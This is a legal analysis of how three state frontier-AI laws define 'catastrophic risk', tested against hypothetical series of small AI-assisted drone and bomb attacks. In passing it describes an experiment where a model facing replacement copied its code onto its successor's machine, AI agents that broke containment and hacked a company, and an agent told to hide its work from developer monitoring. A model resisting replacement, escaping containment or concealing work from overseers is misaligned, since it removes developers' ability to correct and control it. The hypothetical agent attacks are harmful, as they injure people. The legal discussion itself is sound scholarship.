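# Single-incident and material-contribution requirements in state AI laws, applied to many small AI-assisted drone and bomb attacks

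## The laws and the definition they share

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three laws use the same defined term, "catastrophic risk". It roughly means a risk that such a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition suits a disaster that happens at one time and place, such as the release of a biological weapon. It is much less clear how it applies to a long series of small drone or bomb attacks, in which many attackers get help from the same model and each attack hurts only a few people. The total harm could be several times the threshold even if no single attack came near it.

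California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then repealed that text and replaced it with a new article. The replacement, chapter 96 of the Laws of 2026, appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, though some of its main duties start a year later.

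Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, judged in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will run the same models in all three states and everywhere else. More states may also adopt the template. CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, grouped the three laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus.

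### Who the laws cover

A "frontier model" is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and adapts to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York adopted this revenue test only with the 2026 replacement. The earlier New York text set the threshold by computing power.

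Most of the duties fall on large developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses name only large developers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no such express limit. None of the three laws covers a model below the computing threshold, however much it helps an attacker.

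### What depends on the term

The central duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework", which the statutes define as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer must cover ten topics in its framework, including the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer chooses the thresholds itself, but must then follow its framework. The framework does not have to cover risks that fall outside the statutory definition of catastrophic risk.

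Several other provisions use the same term. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" is one of four kinds of critical safety incident, which developers must report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these incidents from retaliation when they disclose a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk.

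| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
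| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

A large developer risks a penalty under these laws if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds failure to obtain an audit. None of these provisions makes a developer liable for an attack. If a model helped someone kill 200 people and its developer had met all these requirements, the attorney general could collect nothing from the developer under the penalty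 clauses.

Victims gain no new claim either. New York and Illinois expressly decline to create a private right of action, and California's SB 53 has one civil penalty, which only the attorney general can seek. Winshell reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) that the bill's liability provisions were removed before it passed. All three laws preserve existing rights and remedies, so someone injured in an attack could still sue the developer for negligence under ordinary tort law. New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

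Brookings reads SB 53 as more demanding in *What is California's AI safety law*, which describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. The legislature's findings offer some support for this reading, stating that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. But no operative section turns that statement into an obligation with a penalty attached. A court in a negligence suit might look to the statement, or to a developer's published framework, when deciding what reasonable care required, though the duty would then come from tort law rather than from SB 53.

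The disclosure reading also fits the laws' purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a response to an evidence problem, in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. So the state has companies disclose what they know about the risks and gives public bodies the means to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. On this view, the definition mostly affects what information developers must provide. If many small attacks fall outside it, the attackers are still criminals and the developer can still be sued, but these laws would not require the developer to assess the danger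 of such attacks, plan for it in its framework or publish its findings.

### The definition in five tests

The definition is a single long sentence, and it is easier to handle in pieces. A risk has to pass all five of these tests:

1. Listed conduct. The incident must involve a frontier model doing one of three things. It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.
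2. Single incident. The harm must be one "arising from a single incident".
3. Size. Either "more than 50 people" must die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses must exceed $1 billion.
4. Material contribution. The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must "materially contribute" to that harm.
5. Foreseeable and material risk. The prospect of all this must be a "foreseeable and material risk".

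"Casualties" here means deaths and serious injuries, which count together towards the 50. Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. Under the fifth test, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before it has hurt anyone, so a developer has to judge that risk without knowing which attacks will happen. The definition has two separate materiality requirements, one for the risk and one for the contribution.

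The definition excludes three kinds of risk. The first comes from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The second comes from lawful activity of the federal government. The third comes from harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

The better reading of the definition is that the casualties, like the property damage, must come from a single incident, though this is an inference from the text and not a court's holding. The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the property clause, so a lawyer could argue that they limit only the property damage and that the 50 casualties could be spread over any number of events. But the list of conduct is attached to the same words. If they did not apply to casualties, neither would the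 list, and its mention of murder and assault would matter only where somebody lost property.

Much of the difficulty comes from terms the statutes leave undefined. None of the three defines "single incident", "materially contribute", "serious injury" or "foreseeable", though all three define "model weight" and "affiliate". New York's new office can make rules to implement the law and might use that power to fill some of these gaps. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the statute does not require this for its other definitions, including that of "catastrophic risk".

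### Do the three texts differ?

The list of conduct in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches California's word for word, as set out in AGORA's archive copy, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). New York's list matches as well. Capitalization and punctuation vary, and New York spells out "fifty" where the others use a numeral, but the substance is the same.

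The only real variation in the definition is within California's SB 53. The law's whistleblower provisions repeat the definition but replace "frontier model" with "foundation model", a term that also covers models below the computing threshold. An employee of a frontier developer might therefore be protected for disclosing a danger from a smaller model that the company's published framework does not have to cover.

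Summaries of the laws are less reliable than the statutes themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine correctly calls the three definitions "virtually identical", but its paraphrase of the listed crimes includes fraud, which the statutes do not list. The closest crime they list is "theft by false pretense".

New York's RAISE Act, as codified, sets the casualty threshold at "more than fifty people" (New York State Senate, *Section 1420 Definitions*, 2026). Descriptions of the act often give the figure as 100, which comes from earlier texts. An attack with 60 casualties passes the size test in all three states.

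A 2026 incident showed that listed conduct is not enough by itself. OpenAI's agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The incident seems to have involved two of the three kinds of listed conduct, since a hack is a cyberattack and a breakout looks much like evading control. It presumably fell short because it caused no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

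### Forty attacks in a year

To compare the tests, suppose that in one year a single frontier model helps with 40 attacks with drones or explosives. Each attack leaves four casualties, or 160 in all. Total property damage is far below $1 billion, so only the casualty count matters.

Each attack causes four casualties, less than a tenth of the threshold, but the year's 40 attacks together cause more than three times the threshold. Any reading of "single incident" that joins at least thirteen of the attacks is enough to pass the size test, because twelve attacks cause 48 casualties and thirteen cause 52.

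The numbers stay the same in four variants:

- (a) The attackers have no connection with one another. Each gets help from the model separately.
- (b) One group carries out all 40 attacks under one plan, spread over the year.
- (c) One AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software and machines, carries out all 40 attacks with no human oversight.
- (d) One group strikes all 40 sites within an hour.

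Variants (b) and (d) have the same kind of attacker and the same kind of plan, and differ only in timing, so any difference in their legal outcomes is due to timing. Variant (b) adds a common plan to (a) and keeps the same dates. In variant (c), the model attacks people itself, while in the others it helps humans who do. This difference is directly relevant to the second kind of listed conduct, which requires the absence of meaningful human oversight.

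The model's contribution is also hardest to establish in variant (a). The same advice might be decisive for one attacker and useless to another who already knew how to proceed, so an investigator would have to assess its effect 40 times, each time from a separate set of evidence.

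## Which attacks involve conduct the definition counts

All three statutes count harm only when it arises from an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so a bombing that injures 500 people falls outside the definition unless a model did something on the list. The list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (the weapons limb), unsupervised crimes and cyberattacks (the autonomy limb), and models that evade control (the control limb). No court ruling settles what these limbs mean, so how they apply to drones and explosives has to be argued from the text.

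Some summaries omit this requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's account of SB 315, lists the casualties and the conduct as alternatives, so a model that helped a human bomber injure 500 people would meet the definition on the casualties alone. Another firm's summary, Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), says the harm must both exceed the threshold and come from an incident involving listed conduct. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly supports Mayer Brown's version.

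### Ordinary bombs and the weapons limb

Crowell & Moring also replaces the four weapon types with "weapon of mass destruction", a phrase that covers ordinary bombs in federal criminal law because it includes "any destructive device" (U.S. Code, 2020). California's Penal Code, as the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces it, extends the phrase to aircraft and certain vehicles used to cause widespread injury by fire or explosion, which might include an armed drone. The AI laws name only the four types and adopt neither definition. A model's advice on building an ordinary bomb or arming a drone therefore falls outside the weapons limb, however expert the advice is and however many people the weapon hurts.

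The argument that every bomb is a chemical weapon because explosives are chemicals is weak. The federal definition puts destructive devices and weapons that work through "toxic or poisonous chemicals" in separate paragraphs, and none of the chemical warfare agents named in California's Penal Code (nerve, choking, blood, blister and incapacitating agents) works by blast. An explosive attack on a chemical store is a closer case, since the Penal Code treats the deliberate release of a hazardous industrial chemical as use of a weapon of mass destruction if the person intends harm. But the AI laws require a chemical "weapon" and do not refer to the Penal Code's definition.

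A bomb that scatters radioactive material is the edge case. California's Penal Code includes such devices among "nuclear or radiological agents", and a separate federal crime covers weapons that release dangerous levels of radiation. None of the AI laws defines a radiological weapon, but a court would very likely count this bomb as one.

It is less clear whether the definition counts a model's help with only the explosive when the attacker already has the radioactive material. The phrase "assistance in the creation or release" favors counting it, since the explosive is part of the weapon and the text does not require the model to have information about what the finished device will contain. But the help would be identical to help with an ordinary bomb, and a developer testing its model could not tell the two apart. Drones raise a similar question. Expert help in using a drone to spread a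 biological agent is help with the agent's release, even if the model contributes only information about drones.

The help must also be "expert-level", which the statutes leave undefined, and a separate exclusion removes risks from publicly accessible information.

### Four degrees of human involvement

The autonomy limb is the most likely to cover a conventional attack, because it covers murder and assault with any weapon. But it applies only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and humans carry out most AI-assisted attacks.

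| Case | What the person does | Does the autonomy limb apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers questions | Plans and carries out the attack | Almost certainly not |
| An agent plans the attack | Decides to go ahead and launches it | Probably not |
| An agent plans and attacks on request | Sets the goal, then leaves | Probably |
| An agent attacks unprompted | Nothing | Yes |

The best argument for counting a chatbot's advice under the autonomy limb relies on accomplice law. A person who knowingly helps a killer can be guilty of murder, so the advice might be conduct that would be murder if a human gave it. If nobody at the developer was watching, the advice might also count as unsupervised. However, the user directs the conversation and decides what to do with the answers, which looks like meaningful intervention. The argument is also too broad, because if advice alone could satisfy the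 autonomy limb, there would be little need for a weapons limb to cover advice on nerve agents, or for a rule that such advice must be expert-level.

When an AI agent plans an attack and a person launches it, the agent may do nearly all of the work, but the person still decides whether the attack happens, and that intervention is hard to call meaningless. The hardest case would be one in which a person approves 40 attacks with one click and knows nothing about the targets. A court might treat the click as a formality, though the person knew it would start a series of attacks.

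The autonomy limb is harder to apply when a person sets the goal and leaves. It seems better to say that the agent acted without human oversight, intervention or supervision, because people do those things while the conduct is going on, and here nobody was doing any of them. Ordering the attack could instead count as a decisive human intervention, so that the agent never acted without one. But if an initial order were enough to take an attack outside the autonomy limb, that limb would cover only agents that attack on their own initiative, and the control limb probably covers most of those already.

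California's legislative findings also support this argument. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, they list "both malicious uses and malfunctions" as sources of catastrophic risk and give AI-enabled hacking as an example. The New York State Senate's text has a shorter version of this finding that doesn't mention malicious uses, and the Illinois act has no such findings, so the argument is strongest in California.

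The statutes do not specify whose oversight counts. Suppose an attacker orders an agent to strike, watches it on video and could call it off at any time. The attacker is supervising the agent in the ordinary sense of the word. If that supervision counts, closer supervision by the attacker makes the attack less likely to meet the definition. A court could avoid this result by reading "meaningful" oversight as oversight that aims to prevent harm, but the text has no such limit. The plain reading also has a rationale, since criminal law can already punish a person who runs an attack.

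An autonomous drone does not by itself satisfy the limb either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, notes that lethal autonomous weapons are typically narrow AI systems built for that purpose. Such software is not a foundation model, so it cannot be a frontier model. If a frontier model wrote the drone's software and a person launched the drone, the model would only have helped to prepare the attack, even if the drone found its target alone.

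### When a model's conduct would be murder or assault

The autonomy limb also requires conduct that would be one of the listed crimes "if the conduct had been committed by a human". FindLaw's *California First Degree Murder Laws* explains that murder in California requires malice, which can mean a deliberate intent to kill or extreme recklessness about other people's safety. The AI laws give no guidance on applying this to a machine. The most workable approach is to ask whether a human who took the same actions with the same information would have malice, as someone who knowingly flew a bomb into a crowd would. A court would then not have to decide whether a model can intend anything.

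This approach leaves a gap if the user deceives the agent, for example by giving it good reason to believe that a crowded site is an empty test range. A human with the same belief might not be guilty of murder or assault. In *People v. Williams*, the Supreme Court of California held that assault does not require a specific intent to injure, but does require actual knowledge of the facts that make the use of force on someone the probable result. A deceived agent could therefore cause 60 casualties without engaging in listed conduct, unless a court attributed the user's knowledge to it.

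The three AI laws share their wording, but states define the crimes they name differently. In California, assault is an unlawful attempt to injure someone by a person with the present ability to do so (*People v. Chance*, Supreme Court of California, 2008), so an attack that wounds people easily qualifies. The Illinois Criminal Code defines assault as making someone reasonably fear a battery, and treats battery as a separate crime, which is not on the AI laws' list. On a strict reading, an agent that wounded people without warning in Illinois might have committed no listed crime. A court would probably reject this reading, since the definition expressly counts serious injuries.

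### Attacks that destroy only property

The list omits arson and vandalism. Arson is a separate crime in California. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 451* shows that it covers willfully and maliciously burning any structure, forest land or property, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Suppose an AI agent with no human oversight uses drones to burn down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses in one night. The damage is twice the property threshold, but the burning is not murder, assault or extortion. It does not appear to be theft either, because the agent took nothing and California grades theft by the value of the property "taken", according to the California State Assembly's *SB 55*, an analysis of an unrelated bill.

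The answer changes if someone dies. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 189* shows that California treats murder by explosive and murder committed during arson as first-degree murder. If a night guard died in the fire, the agent's conduct could be murder, which the definition lists. The property threshold is separate from the casualty threshold, so that one death could bring the whole $2 billion within the definition.

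The definition could also cover the attack if the agent hacked the site's security systems, which would be a cyberattack, or demanded money first, which could be extortion. So it may cover an agent that burns the warehouses after their owner refuses to pay, but not one that burns them without demanding anything.

The statutes do not explain why they omit arson. A broader draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025, covered any "serious or violent felony" with "limited human intervention". The property threshold has a purpose even without arson, since cyberattacks and thefts can cause billion-dollar losses. A court would therefore have little basis for adding arson to the list.

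### Models that evade control

The control limb does not require a crime, so it could cover the burned warehouses if the agent had escaped the control of its developer or user. It fits ordinary misuse poorly, because a model that obeys a malicious user is not evading that user's control. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports a narrow reading. It classes loss of control as a kind of malfunction, separate from malicious use, and its examples involve models acting against people's wishes. In one example, from an experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor.

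The contrary argument relies on the phrase "developer or user", since evading the control of either one is enough. A user may jailbreak a model with a prompt that gets it to ignore its restrictions. The model then does things its developer has tried to prevent, and in that sense it is outside the developer's control.

The control limb requires the model to do the evading, but in a jailbreak the user does it. If every jailbreak counted, the control limb would also cover much ordinary bomb advice, and the limits in the weapons and autonomy limbs would have little effect. The definition of a critical safety incident also supports the narrower reading, because it lists unauthorized access to model weights separately from loss of control.

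The argument is stronger if a user tells an agent to hide its work from the developer's monitoring and the agent does so. The model itself then evades the developer, and the text does not require it to do so on its own initiative. An attack carried out by people might therefore fall within the list if they had an agent conceal their planning. It is unclear how closely the concealment must be connected to the attack, since the text requires only an incident "involving" the evasion.

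### The forty attacks

Leaving aside the concealment argument, variants (a), (b) and (d) involve no listed conduct, because people carry out the attacks. Variant (d) falls outside the definition even though all 160 casualties occur within an hour, and so would a single bombing with 500 casualties if people carried it out. Replacing "single incident" with a yearly total would not bring any of these attacks into the definition unless the legislature also changed the list of conduct.

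Variant (c) involves conduct the definition counts, because an AI agent with no human oversight kills and wounds people, which would be murder and assault if a human did it. If someone ordered the 40 attacks and then left, whether the conduct counts depends on whether the initial order is meaningful intervention. Variant (c) is the only one of the four whose outcome could depend on how a court counts incidents.

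In a mixed case, the group in variant (b) carries out 39 attacks itself and hands the last one to an unsupervised agent. If the common plan makes all 40 attacks a single incident, that incident literally involves listed conduct, and all 160 casualties might count even though the agent caused only four. A court might instead require the listed conduct to have caused the casualties. If each attack is its own incident, only the agent's attack involves listed conduct, and its four casualties are far below the threshold.

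## What "single incident" can mean

None of the three AI laws defines "incident". If the word means one attack, the unsupervised agent in variant (c) causes 40 incidents with four casualties each. If it can cover everything the agent did that year, there is one incident with 160 casualties. But a court would first have to decide whether "arising from a single incident" applies to casualties.

### Does the phrase limit casualties?

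The definition mentions casualties, then property damage, then the incident. A reader can group these pieces in two ways:

- Both harms: (more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage) arising from a single incident that involves listed conduct.
- Property only: more than 50 casualties, or (more than $1 billion in property damage arising from a single incident that involves listed conduct).

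If the single-incident requirement applies only to property damage, all four variants pass the size test, because their 160 casualties could come from any number of incidents. The casualties also need not involve the listed conduct, since the list is attached to the word "incident". Ordinary bomb-making advice to 40 unconnected attackers could then count, as long as the model's contribution was material and the risk was foreseeable.

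A respectable argument for the property-only grouping rests on the last-antecedent rule, which California courts use. Under this rule, a qualifying phrase applies to the words immediately before it, not to more remote ones. Bird (1982), in *White v. County of Sacramento*, applied the rule for a unanimous Supreme Court of California. A deputy sheriff had lost a specialist post and its extra pay, and he could appeal only if this was a "punitive action". The statute defined that term with a list that included demotion and reduction in salary and ended with "transfer for purposes of punishment". The county argued that the last four words limited every item, so a pay cut for poor performance did not count. Bird held that they limited only "transfer". She noted that no comma separated the phrase from the list, and that "or" normally introduces a separate category.

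The AI definition has the same features. AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* all omit a comma before "arising" and separate the two harms with "or". Based on these features alone, a lawyer would conclude that only the property damage has to come from a single incident.

However, Bird also described two exceptions, and the AI definition seems to fit both. One applies when the closing phrase fits the earlier words as naturally as the last. The phrase in *White* did not, because a reprimand is always a punishment and a "written reprimand for purposes of punishment" would be redundant. But deaths and injuries arise from incidents just as property damage does.

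Courts also set the rule aside when the act as a whole requires a different reading. Under the property-only grouping, a developer would have to plan for any foreseeable and material risk that its model would contribute to more than 50 deaths, in any way and over any period. Bad medical advice to thousands of users over several years could qualify. The list, which is largely deadly conduct, would also limit only which property damage counts, and a legislature is unlikely to have wanted that.

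The U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted similar sentences in different ways. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016, reproduced by FindLaw), a ten-year minimum sentence depended on an earlier conviction for one of three kinds of sexual offense, and the list ended with the words "involving a minor or ward". The victim in Lockhart's earlier case was an adult. The majority held that the closing words limited only the last offense, so his conviction counted. It relied on the last-antecedent rule and on section headings in the federal criminal code that closely matched the list, but accepted that context can overcome the rule.

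In her dissent in *Lockhart v. United States*, Kagan (2016) argued that a phrase at the end of a list of parallel items normally modifies all of them, a principle lawyers call the series-qualifier canon. In her example, someone who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie" does not want an actor from some other film. Kagan allowed an exception for lists whose items are too different to share the phrase. Casualties and property damage are similar enough to share one, since both are harms an incident can cause.

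Five years later, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the canon to a law on automatic dialing equipment that could store or produce phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator". The Court held that the generator requirement applied to storing as well as producing, partly because the two verbs belonged to one integrated clause and shared an object. The AI definition has a comparable structure, in which the developer's activity must "materially contribute to" the casualties or the property damage. But the Court also relied on the comma before "using", and the AI laws have no comma in that position.

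Justice Alito agreed with the result in *Duguid* but warned against treating the canon as a rule. One of his counterexamples was a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet", where nobody would apply the neck length to the rhinos. He thought that the sense of a sentence usually settles its meaning. *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* (Crews 2021) endorses his doubts. These federal decisions do not bind state courts interpreting state laws, but Alito's approach probably helps the both-harms grouping most, because the argument for it from sense is stronger than the one from punctuation.

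Later California cases also rely less on grammar. Werdegar (2001), in *Renee J. v. Superior Court (Orange County Social Services Agency)*, found the canons "of little assistance" and decided a similar dispute by purpose and drafting history. The closing requirement in that case applied only to the second of two clauses. The legislature had labeled the clauses (A) and (B), which was part of the reason for reading each as standing alone, but the AI definition does not label its two harms.

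Jenkins (2022), in *Yahoo Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA*, identified another limit of the last-antecedent rule. The rule cannot choose between a whole phrase and its final word, because both come immediately before the qualifier. A lawyer could say the same of the AI definition, where "arising" might modify the property clause or the entire description of harm. The comparison is imperfect, because the dispute was about an insurance contract and the disputed phrase was not a list. Jenkins noted that the rule works best on lists, and the AI definition does have a short list.

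Law firms' paraphrases differ on whether "single incident" applies to both the casualties and the property damage. Davis Wright Tremaine adds a comma before "arising from a single incident", and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts one before "in a single incident". Both commas suggest that the phrase covers both harms. Mayer Brown (2025) labels the casualties (a) and the property damage (b), and includes the single-incident phrase in (b). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also separates the two harms, by giving the property damage its own verb, "result in". These last two wordings are probably just choices of style, as neither firm argues that the phrase covers only property damage. A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes catastrophic risks as those that would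 cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". It omits the single-incident requirement for both harms, so it supports neither reading.

Overall, the both-harms grouping is better, mainly because of the list of conduct. A court that gave more weight to punctuation could still disagree.

No court decision, legal article or law-firm note seems to interpret "single incident". Even a fairly detailed guide to SB 53, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, only restates the words. The readings that follow are therefore arguments from the text.

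### The attack or the model's conduct

If casualties must come from a single incident, the incident could be either the attack that hurts people or the model's conduct that made the attack possible. For an unsupervised AI agent, these are largely the same thing, because the agent's conduct is the attack. Under the weapons limb, they are separate events. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent in March and the person releases it in June, the casualties happen in June, but the model's only involvement was in March.

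Under the definition, the developer's activity contributes to a harm, the harm arises from an incident, and the incident involves the model doing something on the list. If the incident is the release in June, it "involves" the model's help only in a loose sense, as a car crash can involve a bad repair done months before. If the incident is the help in March, "involving" fits easily, but it is odd to call a conversation an incident when nobody has yet been hurt.

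Elsewhere, the laws use "incident" for both kinds of event. A "critical safety incident" can be harm that has already happened, including harm from a catastrophic risk. It can also be a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and there may then be no victim. The laws also require urgent disclosure when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", so an incident can come before the injuries it leads to. This usage weakens any argument that an incident must be the moment when people are hurt, but it does not settle the question.

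### The event reading

On the event reading, a single incident is one attack, bounded in time and place. This reading relies on ordinary usage, in which an incident is a particular occurrence rather than a pattern, and on the word "single", which rules out adding occurrences together. The harm must arise from that one occurrence, so 40 bombings on 40 dates are 40 incidents, even if the same people planned them all.

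The limits on time and place apply to the attack but not to its effects. If someone releases a pathogen in one railway station and the infection kills people in ten cities over two months, all the deaths arise from one release. The event reading therefore still covers a biological attack, which is the laws' main example.

The best textual support for reading "single incident" as one event rather than a long campaign comes from the reporting rules. All three laws provide for reports that give "the date" of a critical safety incident. These rules, with their short deadlines, suit an event on a particular day much better than a year-long campaign. The support is only indirect, since "critical safety incident" is defined separately. One kind is unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, and the access and the injury may have different dates.

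The event reading is harder to defend for property crimes. The autonomy limb lists extortion and "theft by false pretense", which often reach large sums through many smaller losses. If an AI agent with no human oversight tricked a million people out of $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion. Under the event reading, each deception might be a separate $2,000 incident, so the fraud would not meet the definition. A single theft can exceed $1 billion, so the word "theft" would still have some effect, but listing much of the other conduct would have very little.

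The text also has no test for how far apart two attacks must be to count as separate incidents. Two bombs that explode a minute apart in the same station are surely one incident, but two that explode an hour apart at opposite ends of a city might be one or two.

### The scheme reading

The scheme reading treats all attacks under a common plan as a single incident. One incident can have several parts, as when a gunman shoots people in three rooms of a building. Arguably, the gunman's purpose joins those shootings more than their shared location does. If so, a common purpose can also join attacks in different buildings or on different days.

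The fraud example is the best argument for this reading, because a million deceptions under one plan look like one large crime. The autonomy limb also refers to a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can consist of many acts. There is also a practical argument, because if separate attacks never counted together, a group could cause any amount of harm without meeting the single-incident requirement, as long as it kept each attack small.

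The main objection is that "incident" is an unusual word for a plan that takes a year to carry out. Lawyers have better terms, such as "scheme, or course of conduct", which an earlier text of SB 53 used in addition to a single incident. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text also define "person" to include a group of people "acting in concert", so the drafters had words for joint action but did not use them for incidents. This last point is fairly weak, since broad definitions of "person" are routine and are meant to settle who the law covers.

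Under the scheme reading, the number of incidents also depends on what the attackers intended, which a developer may be unable to find out. The developer's records could look the same for months whether 40 attacks came from one disciplined group or from strangers who share an ideology.

### The cause reading

The cause reading starts with the model instead of the attackers:

1. The harm must arise from the incident, so the incident is a cause of the harm.
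2. The incident must involve the model doing something on the list, so the model's conduct is what makes it relevant to these laws.
3. One continuous run of conduct, such as one conversation or one task that an agent carries out, is a single thing that the model does.
4. So all the harm that follows from one run arises from a single incident, even if it happens in many attacks.

The weapons limb gives the cause reading its strongest support, because it describes the model's help rather than the attack. Suppose one conversation enables someone to make a nerve agent, which they release in five cities on five different days, with 20 casualties in each city. Under the event reading, these are five incidents, all below the threshold, while under the cause reading they are one incident with 100 casualties. It would be surprising if this danger fell outside the laws just because the attacker divided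 the supply.

Premise 2 is the weakest step. An incident that involves some conduct may be distinct from that conduct. If the drafters had wanted to count runs of model behavior, they could have referred to harm "arising from a frontier model doing" something on the list, without mentioning an incident. The cause reading makes the words "single incident involving" nearly redundant, and courts try to avoid such readings.

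Premise 3 also leads to some strange results. If a model gives the same answer to 40 attackers in 40 conversations, that counts as 40 runs. If it gives the answer once and the user sends it to 39 others, that counts as one run, though the attackers have the same information and cause the same harm. With agents, one command could start 40 copies of a model, each with its own target, and a court could see this as one task or 40.

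On the text alone, the event reading is the most natural for attacks that people carry out on separate days. The cause reading is stronger when one AI agent carries out the attacks on a single instruction, because the attacks are then the model's own conduct and that conduct is more closely connected to the incident. The scheme reading best explains large frauds, but it is the hardest to reconcile with the word "incident".

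### Is the model's release the incident?

A broader version of the cause reading treats the model's release as the single incident. The developer made one decision to release it, and without that decision none of the 40 attackers could have got the model's help. The definition refers to whether "deployment" will materially contribute to the harm. If the release is the common cause of all 160 casualties, perhaps they all arise from one incident.

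The words "involving a frontier model doing any of the following" make it hard to treat a model's release as the single incident. They require the model to do something, but the developer carries out the release, and at that point the model has not yet advised or attacked anyone. If a release "involves" everything the model later does, the incident would last as long as the model remained available and would include millions of harmless conversations along with the harmful ones.

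The definition also mentions deployment separately from the incident, since the developer's deployment must contribute to harm that arises from an incident. If the deployment were the incident, it would have to contribute to harm arising from itself, which is redundant. The word "single" would also have no effect, because all the harm from one released model would automatically have a single source. The definition would then set a lifetime total for each model, and a legislature that wanted this could have left out the reference to an incident.

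The laws treat one earlier event, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, even to one person. If the 40 attackers had used a stolen copy of the model, the theft could be reportable after the first injury. The drafters did not list an ordinary release alongside unauthorized access, which makes it less likely that they thought of a release as an incident. The release argument is the weakest way to join the attacks in variant (a), though it is the only one that works without a plan or a shared run of conduct.

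### Counting the forty attacks

The table gives the number of casualties in the largest single incident under each reading. It covers only the single-incident test. Variants (a), (b) and (d) would still fail for lack of listed conduct, regardless of their casualty numbers.

| Variant | Event reading | Scheme reading | Cause reading (one run) | Release as incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Unconnected attackers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 160 |
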